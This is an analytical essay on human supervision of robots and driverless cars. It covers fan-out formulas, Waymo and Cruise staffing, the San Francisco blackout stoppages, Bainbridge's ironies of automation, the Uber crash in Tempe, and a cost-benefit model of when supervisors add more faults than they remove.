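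1X said it would automate a large part of NEO's functions in 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero*. That July, Vargas (2026) still judged in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot's impressive hands needed reliable autonomy before they could handle everyday chores. On October 25, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset.

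These accounts suggest that NEO depended heavily on people, but a press trial can't establish how often operators take over in customers' homes. That would require counting the hours NEO works and the hours a person drives it. Promotional videos are an even poorer guide. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website, checked ten videos by robot makers and found that three stated that the robot was acting autonomously and five did not state whether it was. It had not checked the one from 1X.

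An employee who drives NEO through a whole chore is doing housework remotely rather than supervising, and is also recording a demonstration. By the reasoning of Ross and colleagues, a robot learns less about its own mistakes from such recordings than from takeovers. 1X would probably learn more per hour if its employees let NEO try first and stepped in when it failed.

### Corrections as a reason to keep supervisors

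A company can therefore have a reason to keep people supervising its robots even when neither the law nor the current customer requires it, because their corrections improve the next version. SMARTmania reports that Bernt Børnich, the founder and head of 1X, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide the data the company needs to improve it. According to BGR, the Chinese manufacturer Unitree also tells customers that most tasks will need teleoperation so that its robots can learn.

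Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the same idea a "data flywheel" in *Learning While Deploying*. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, trained one policy on the experience of 16 two-armed robots, including any interventions by human operators. The policy averaged a 95 per cent success rate on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. If more robots produce more data, and that data improves the robots, a company could reasonably pay for supervision that loses money at first.

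As failures become rare, each correction takes more watching and improves the robot less. An operator watching a robot that fails in three attempts out of four can record a correction on most attempts. If the robot fails once in 100 attempts, the operator has to watch about 100 for each correction, and removing that failure would raise the success rate by only one percentage point. The operator doesn't have to keep watching if the robot's software requests help, but the software can do this only for failures it can detect.

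Engineers are also finding ways to train robots with fewer corrections. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model to suggest why a person intervened, so that the correction can also be applied to similar situations. With five to eight corrections per task, it reached 61.0 per cent average task progress on real robots, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a shared policy on the experience of up to 96 robots without additional expert corrections.

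Some corrections will stay valuable for longer. A correction that prevents a rare but dangerous mistake may justify many hours of watching, and *UniIntervene* (2026), which automates much of the intervening, still relies on people for rare or unsafe failures. Robots will also keep failing in new ways if a company keeps adding chores and homes. Training data is therefore a good reason to supervise a robot that is still learning new work, but a weak one once the robot reliably repeats a few tasks in a setting that seldom changes.

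## How many robots one person can supervise

A person who watches a single robot all day costs about as much as a person who does the job by hand, so supervision is cheap only when one person can supervise many robots. Researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can handle without any standing idle for lack of attention.

### Calculating fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive fan-out from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work unaided before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person takes to get it working properly again.

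A robot that works alone for the neglect time and then receives help for the interaction time takes up this fraction of one person's attention:

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

The number of such robots that fill the person's whole day is the inverse of the fraction, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works for 20 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the neglect time is 40 times the interaction time, so the fan-out is 41. The person helps the other 40 robots while the first one works. A car that somebody steers remotely has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

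A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle. A more autonomous robot may also need more elaborate instructions, which lengthens the interaction time and can cancel the gain from the longer neglect time.

Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea on simulated robots that had to find targets among trees and rocks. They first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it stopped making progress, but the result was consistently longer than the neglect time in actual use. People redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and they set short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. So a distrustful supervisor will handle fewer robots than a trusting one,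 even if the distrust is unjustified.

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood break it into four parts: choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to choose from, and so does recalling, because someone who has just dealt with 40 other robots will probably remember little about this one.

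The formula also assumes that each robot needs help just as the person finishes with another. In practice two robots often need help at the same time, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 30 seconds, the fan-out in the earlier example falls from 41 to 21. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another robot, or because the person has lost track of events and hasn't noticed that it needs help.

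Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction in a simulation where each operator supervised four military drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators were slow to notice problems. Even in a highly automated version, where operators dealt only with exceptions, the reduction was 36 per cent. The paper also cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Someone supervising 41 of the robots in the example would be busy all the time. To stay below 70 per cent, they could supervise at most 28, before allowing for any waiting.

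Being slow to notice problems mainly affects supervisors who have to watch for them. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied people who watched only two robots but had six video streams to follow. A remote assistant who receives a request from a car doesn't have to discover the problem. This probably helps explain why robotaxi companies can have far more vehicles per person than the one to 12 aircraft that operators managed in the simulations Cummings and Mitchell review.

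### Staffing at Waymo and Cruise

By Waymo's figures, about 70 agents were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This is close to the 41 in the example only by coincidence. Waymo's number is a staffing ratio, and nobody has published the neglect and interaction times needed to calculate its fan-out.

The ratio also overstates how many moving cars each agent covers, because the whole fleet is never on the road at once. If half of it were driving, there would be about 21 cars per agent. But the 70 agents include the team that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer may be free to answer routine questions.

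The distance the cars travel is another way to estimate the workload. Waymo's fleet covers more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour that an agent is on duty. Converting this into requests would require knowing how many the cars send per mile, which Waymo does not disclose.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The New York Times reported that remote workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to The Robot Report. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied on an internet forum in 2023 that people assisted the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban areas. The company later added that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, Gizmodo reported.

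A car that needs help 2 to 4 per cent of the time has a theoretical fan-out of 25 to 50. Cruise gave its assistants fewer cars than that, so if each session took one person's full attention, the assistants would have been busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time.

If Waymo's cars sent requests at Cruise's old rate, each Waymo agent would receive one every 42 to 53 seconds, day and night. Agents might just keep up with that on average, but they would probably fall behind at rush hour. Waymo's cars therefore probably send requests less often than Cruise's did, which fits Waymo's claim that its requests per mile have fallen. The comparison is rough, because the two fleets drove in different places.

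Cruise's figures are no longer current. Regulators revoked its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and the company later ceased operations.

### When many cars need help at once

An average rate is a good guide to staffing only if the cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose a company has 800 cars in one city and 70 agents to serve them, and each request takes 30 seconds. The agents can answer 70 × 120 = 8,400 requests an hour. If each car sends a request every 20 minutes, the fleet sends 2,400 an hour, which keeps about 20 agents busy. If the requests are independent, the company should need more than 35 agents only about 0.1 per cent of the time, so its managers could reasonably think 70 is more than enough.

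Now suppose that the traffic lights fail across the city. Each car drives for a minute and a half, reaches a dark junction and needs a 30-second answer before it can continue. Each car would therefore send a request every two minutes, and the fleet would send 24,000 an hour, almost three times what the agents can handle.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But with 8,400 answers an hour for 800 cars, each car gets an answer only every 5.7 minutes and spends 3.7 of those minutes waiting. At any moment about 210 cars are moving, agents are helping 70, and the other 520 are waiting in the road. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out the cars stuck behind the waiting ones.

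The company would need 200 agents to avoid the queue, ten times as many as are busy on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests would be much cheaper. If the software could handle three out of four junctions without help, the fleet would send 6,000 requests an hour, and the original 70 agents could answer them all.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

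Waymo detected dark traffic lights from about noon, and for some hours its cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 3 p.m. it began returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and the agents answered more slowly. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service and hurried to park or recall its cars. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

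Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the reply. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It blamed the delays on a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests.

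According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it can't be certain every car needed the help it received. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had refused to disclose the number of stops, but Waymo released it three weeks later.

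Accounts of a city hearing on March 2, 2026, reported these stops as if each were a separate car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gave a similar number. That is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, so the average was about two long stops per car.

The consequences were still serious. SFCTA says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. While the cars were in the way, the people who could have helped the city move them were hard to reach. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

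At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the communication failures. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that the company forecasts demand and can increase remote assistance to match, but it evidently didn't do so quickly enough that evening. Its representatives would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, or when the company would have more capacity for emergencies.

A shortage of agents may not be the whole explanation. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place within one hour and each had needed a confirmation, seventy agents could have answered in time at 30 seconds each. But the real requests may have taken longer, some cars may have sent several at one junction, and the agents had other cities to serve.

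Waymo may also have distributed the requests badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has seen companies across the industry with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. He noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front of it does. Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), similarly saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

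Other accounts attribute the problem to the mobile network. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says the cars lost contact with their base when 5G service failed. Lost connections may well have made things worse, but Waymo's filing doesn't mention them, and a backlog of requests could have built up only if many cars could still send them.

### An outdated check or a necessary one

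Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now revising them to suit its present scale. If this is right, the cars could have crossed most of the junctions with dark signals safely by themselves, and they blocked the streets because of a human check that was no longer needed. The check would have made sense when Waymo had few cars and little experience of such junctions. It caused almost no trouble on ordinary days, so nobody had much reason to remove it as the fleet grew.

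Waymo's remedies fit this explanation. The company can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic signals. It also now alerts staff when such requests suddenly increase.

Critics thought the power cut had exposed robotaxis' dependence on people. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake or a fire. Missy Cummings, co-author of the 2008 paper on waiting times, told Reuters that remote staff are meant to be there when the system doesn't respond as it should. In the same report, published in Insurance Journal as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal rules that would guarantee backup staff in a catastrophe. Smith questions whether a car should be called Level 4 if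 it waits for help in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not stop.

But Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer.

The 7,000 crossings support Waymo's explanation less than they seem to, because the company hasn't said how many of them followed a confirmation from an agent. The most useful figure would be how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If that almost never happened, the check was redundant, but if it happened at one crossing in 100, removing the check could have led to about 70 bad decisions that day. Waymo's decision to relax the check suggests that it thought most of the confirmations were unnecessary, although it also had a strong motive to get its cars moving after they blocked an ambulance.

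The critics are right that the cars depended on people, as Waymo had set them up that day. A car that must wait for a person's answer is stuck without one, even if the answer would always have been yes.

Reducing requests for help will not prevent every mass stoppage. On July 4, 2026, holiday traffic in San Francisco delayed Waymo's cars until some ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Remote assistants cannot move a car with a dead battery, so a company also needs enough roadside crews for days when many cars fail at once.

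### Legal limits on the ratio

Governments sometimes limit how many robots one person may supervise. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107, the existing rule for small drones, allows a pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time unless the agency grants a waiver.

The FAA has proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule would let qualified operators fly them without seeking a waiver for each kind of mission. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the final version was still under federal review four days before its due date of December 7, 2026.

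In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that required at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. The United States has no federal ratio. Koopman and Cummings have both proposed extra permit requirements for robotaxi companies whose fleets exceed a certain size, which would make them show that they can cope with a large-scale failure.

A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, and a strict one provides a large reserve. At one person for every three vehicles, the imaginary company with 800 cars would have 267 agents, enough to answer every request in the blackout. But it would need only about 20 of them on an ordinary day, and improving its software would not lower the number the law required.

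A limit on response time avoids this problem, because the company can meet it either by hiring people or by reducing the need for them. KQED reports that a 2024 California law requires robotaxi companies, from July 1, 2026, to connect first responders who phone them to a human operator within 30 seconds. California has not adopted such a limit for requests from the cars themselves.

### What the last supervisor costs

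Suppose that a supervisor costs 40 dollars an hour, including overheads. The cost per robot then depends on how many robots share the supervisor:

| Robots per supervisor | Example | Cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safety operator in every car | $40.00 |
| 3 | The Chinese guidelines of 2023 | $13.33 |
| 15 to 20 | Cruise in 2023 | $2.67 to $2.00 |
| 43 | Waymo in February 2026 | $0.93 |
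| 1,000 | Hypothetical | $0.04 |

Moving from one supervisor per robot to one per 43 saves more than $39 an hour per robot. Removing the remaining supervision saves only another 93 cents. If half the fleet is parked, supervision costs about $1.87 an hour for each car on the road, which is still small.

On the same assumption, Waymo's 70 agents would cost about $470,000 a week, or $1.18 for each of its 400,000 weekly rides. The true figure may well be lower, because about half of the agents work in the Philippines. The estimate leaves out the roadside crews, whom the company would need in any case. Even at Cruise, which had far fewer cars per assistant, Vogt had written that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further".

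This argument becomes weaker as fleets grow. A company pays for better software once, but it pays its agents every hour. At Waymo's ratio, a company with 100,000 vehicles would need about 2,300 agents on duty, at a cost of more than $800 million a year. It would have a strong reason to make its cars send fewer requests.

But that is a reason to give each supervisor more cars, not to remove supervisors altogether. At one agent per 1,000 cars, the same company would spend about $35 million a year, or 4 cents per robot-hour. That would pay for people who could talk to the police, deal with a crash and advise a car in a situation its engineers had not foreseen. Even if the cars very rarely needed such help, the company would save little by removing the last supervisors, and it could lose much more in a single bad incident. It has a far stronger reason to remove a safety operator from each car,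 which saves the full $40 an hour.

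## How well people supervise reliable machines

A few supervisors for a large fleet cost little, but they are useful only if they notice when something goes wrong and respond correctly. Both are harder than they seem, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to specify. The operator keeps what is left, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases, and also has to watch the machine do the automated parts. The operator no longer gets the daily practice on easy cases that comes from doing the whole job by hand, but still has to take over, usually when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than normal.

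A company often automates a decision because a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator supervising the computer then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that same judgement should overrule the computer.

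### Attention, awareness and skill

Bainbridge's paper relies on other people's studies, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of its argument than for others. The best-known part concerns *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Citing Mackworth's laboratory work, published in 1950, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens.

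That limit applies to someone watching a pressure gauge that hardly moves. A safety operator in a car might stay attentive for longer because a city street changes all the time, but the operator is watching for the software's mistakes, which may be rare even on a busy street.

*Complacency*, by contrast, occurs when the operator checks less because the machine has nearly always been right, and it can happen in the first minute of a shift. The research review in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites evidence of complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so supervision tends to get worse as machines become more reliable. The effect is weaker when the task is simple.

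*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had also missed, or followed its faulty prompts, in around 55 per cent of cases. The pilots had the information to detect these errors. The article doesn't name the studies, so the figure is weak evidence.

A supervisor also needs *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what the machine is doing and what will probably happen next. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who takes over suddenly must act with much less background, as Waymo's remote agents do whenever they open a request. That may well be enough to answer a narrow question about a stopped car, but an agent could easily miss something that the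 current picture doesn't show.

Some failures are also hard to see. In one of the tunnel scenarios that Jiang and colleagues simulated, the robot never got stuck but went back down a long tunnel it had already explored. Only a few people noticed and corrected it. Participants were much better at noticing a robot that had stopped against a wall. Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

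Finally, skills decline without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much they valued their skill. She also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

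Loss of skill is probably less of a problem for robotaxis than for most machines, since remote agents can still drive their own cars. It may be worse in a warehouse or a chemical plant, where nobody practises the job at home. The World Economic Forum's article extends the argument to lawyers who review contracts drafted by software, but it does not measure how fast their skill declines.

### The crash in Tempe

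On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, at a place without a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

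| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
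| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

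The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use her steady progress across the road to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to handle real emergencies during that second. The software did not alert her when the second began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake that hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

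Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. One glance, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators logged unusual events, but its data showed no interaction. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

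Complacency explains Vasquez's inattention better than a decline in vigilance over the shift, which does not explain why the programme was playing from the start of the trip. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. The car was an unfinished prototype that Uber should have expected to fail, but it would have seemed reliable to her. Complacency also explains why she broke a rule against phone use, for which she could have been fired, but it does not excuse her doing so.

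Uber had made several choices that left the car dependent on her attention:

- Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had two operators, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cruise was using two at the time, according to Fortune (2019).
- The inward-facing cameras could have revealed the phone use, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so the company knew that this happened. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.
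- Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its automatic brakes avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

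The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). KTNV reported that her plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

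About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took manual control three seconds later. One response proves little about people in general, but it shows that she could react to a warning even with the programme playing. At 45 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the three seconds she took to respond, but the final alert came only a fifth of a second before the crash.

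### When a supervisor adds more faults than they remove

A supervisor can catch a robot's mistakes but can also spoil an act the robot would have done correctly. A simple calculation shows when the supervisor is worth having. Let *f* be the robot's fault rate, the share of its acts that would go wrong if nobody intervened. An act might be crossing one junction or packing one box. Let *d* be the chance that the supervisor catches and corrects a fault, and *w* the chance that the supervisor spoils a correct act.

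The faults that remain are the ones the supervisor misses plus the ones the supervisor creates:

remaining faults = *f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)*w*

Without a supervisor the rate is simply *f*. So supervision reduces the number of faults only if it removes more than it adds:

*fd* > (1 − *f*)*w*

The two sides are equal when *f* = *w* / (*w* + *d*). Suppose that the supervisor catches 70 per cent of faults and spoils one correct act in 10,000. The break-even fault rate is then 0.0001 / 0.7001, or about 1 in 7,000. For a million acts, the results are:

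| Robot's fault rate | Faults with no supervisor | Faults the supervisor misses | Faults the supervisor adds | Total with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 in 7,000 | 143 | 43 | 100 | 143 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 100 | 103 |

The supervisor prevents most of the first robot's faults, but makes the most reliable robot's results about ten times worse. The supervisor is equally good in both cases, but the most reliable robot has very few faults to catch, while the supervisor can still spoil any of its almost one million correct acts.

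These values of *d* and *w* are only illustrations, and *d* probably changes as the robot improves. If complacency reduces *d* to 0.2, supervision stops helping at a much higher fault rate, about 1 in 2,000. But a supervisor who has stopped paying attention may also interfere less, which lowers *w*.

If engineers leave out a safeguard because they are relying on a supervisor, the robot's fault rate rises, even if the supervisor is asleep. The formula misses this effect because it treats the fault rate, *f*, as a property of the robot. In Tempe, for example, Uber suppressed the car's braking partly because it expected a person to act.

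### What changes the break-even point

The calculation assumes the supervisor may interfere with any act. A remote assistant who waits for requests has far fewer opportunities to do harm. Suppose the software of the robot that fails once in 100,000 acts requests help with 1,000 acts in every million, including eight of the ten that would go wrong. With the same *d* and *w*, the assistant prevents between five and six faults and adds about 0.1. The total falls from 10 faults per million acts to about 4.5, even though the robot is far beyond the break-even point for continuous supervision.

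This result depends on the assistant giving good answers. People who have just opened a camera feed to answer a difficult question will probably make mistakes more often than one time in 10,000. In this example, the assistant does more harm than good if they spoil more than about one in 180 of the correct acts they are asked about. A wrong answer such as the one about the school bus in Austin counts towards that rate. Nobody can correct the two faults that the software doesn't recognise.

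Blocking harmful instructions helps in a similar way. If the robot's software blocks nine out of ten, *w* falls to 1 in 100,000 and the break-even fault rate improves to 1 in 70,000. If the software also blocks a fifth of good corrections, the break-even rate improves only to about 1 in 56,000. The filter will also be weakest where the software is unsure of the scene, as it was in Austin.

The severity of errors can matter more than either of these. The calculation so far has treated all errors as equally harmful, but stopping a car unnecessarily usually causes a delay, while missing a fault could kill someone. If one missed fault does as much harm as 1,000 unnecessary stops, the break-even fault rate becomes about 1 in 7 million, and the supervisor is well worth having for all three robots in the table.

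So a supervisor who can only stop the machine may remain useful long after one who can also tell it to go does more harm than good. But stopping can also cause harm. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unexpected braking, but a needless emergency stop on a fast road could cause such a crash.

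### Evidence from people who supervise robots remotely

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the robot did better with human help than alone. In each of four scenarios, a participant could intervene once by giving the robot a new point to travel to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared the area the robot explored with the area it would have explored without help.

Experienced and intermediate operators improved the result significantly. Novices' results did not differ significantly from those of the unaided robot, and some of their interventions made it explore less. In the scenario with the quiet mistake at the junction, the robot did better alone than with human help. Whether human help improved the result therefore depended on the operator's experience and on what the robot was doing.

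The novices didn't realise this. On a scale of one to ten, they rated their confidence in their own interventions at 7.0 on average, slightly above the experts' 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered that question, but a company would still be unwise to choose supervisors by their confidence.

Besides including only five experts, the experiment has two other limits. Each person took part in all four scenarios, but the analysis seems to treat the 108 runs as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The researchers also built a failure into every scenario, so the study shows how well people help a robot in difficulty but gives little evidence of whether they would notice a failure after a month without one.

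Most participants, especially novices, preferred that the robot ask for help. Experienced operators were more willing to step in without being asked. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a company could have novices answer requests and experts monitor continuously, although experts are scarce and would find monitoring dull.

Zhou and colleagues' software records a remote operator's gaze during a session with two robots, then replays some of the moments when the operator looked from one camera view to another and asks the operator why. This is meant to let designers adjust the robots' behaviour so that a robot doing something routine does not draw attention away from one doing something risky. The gaze patterns varied from person to person, which suggests that one screen layout won't suit everybody. The evaluation covered the patterns and the method of explaining them, but not whether operators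 caught more faults.

### What can be done about poor supervision

Bainbridge first recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. She also writes that only an automatic response is fast enough for a failure that develops within seconds, and that engineers should not build the system if they can't provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable. Uber's design did not meet this standard, because it gave a person one second to prevent a death. A robotaxi that stops by itself and then requests advice does meet it, as long as it detects that it needs to stop.

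*Alerts* free people from having to watch for rare events, and Vasquez's earlier takeover suggests that they can work even when the operator is distracted, but they have to come early enough. According to Volvo's simulation, its collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact in Tempe. If Vasquez had again needed three seconds, she would have reacted too late, though the automatic brakes would have started without her 1.4 seconds before impact. The first uncertain detection could have triggered an earlier alert, but people soon learn to ignore a system that sounds an alarm for every uncertain object. Bainbridge adds that too many flashing lights confuse operators, and that somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working.

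Attention monitoring would probably have detected the problem in Tempe. In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez, the operator, looked down seven times for at least three seconds each. Uber later fitted its cars with a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB judged that the new cameras and the return of a second operator had begun to address the failures of oversight, but it gave no figures for their effect on attention. A camera also measures only where the operator's eyes point. Bainbridge observed that operators who are made to write down readings to keep them alert can copy the numbers without noticing what they are.

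A second operator helps most when the machine fails often. If two people each catch 70 per cent of faults independently, together they catch 91 per cent. For the robot that fails once in 1,000 acts, this reduces the total from 400 to 190 faults per million acts, provided that only one of them can touch the controls. For the robot that fails once in 100,000, it makes almost no difference. Two people in one car are also unlikely to be fully independent, because they may talk to each other or each assume that the other is watching.

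Companies can rotate operators to counter declining vigilance. Before the crash, Uber allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours without a break. Afterwards it limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is still four times as long as Bainbridge's half-hour. Shorter turns would not have helped in Tempe, where the operator was distracted from the beginning.

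*Drills* help operators keep their skills. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't practical, practise on a simulator. They need a realistic simulator to practise fast reactions, but they can learn the basic behaviour of the process on a crude one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

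Training alone won't keep people attentive. Vasquez had completed a three-week programme in which Uber simulated jaywalking pedestrians with motorised dummies on a closed course, but that practice was of little use when she wasn't looking at the road.

*Planted test events* would make faults less rare for the supervisor. Bainbridge advises against making the machine fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people with a computer aid performed worse, since they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. A company with remote assistants can avoid this loss of trust by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the real requests, leaving the cars' behavior unchanged. Each answer would show whether the assistant had caught a fault or interfered with a correct action.

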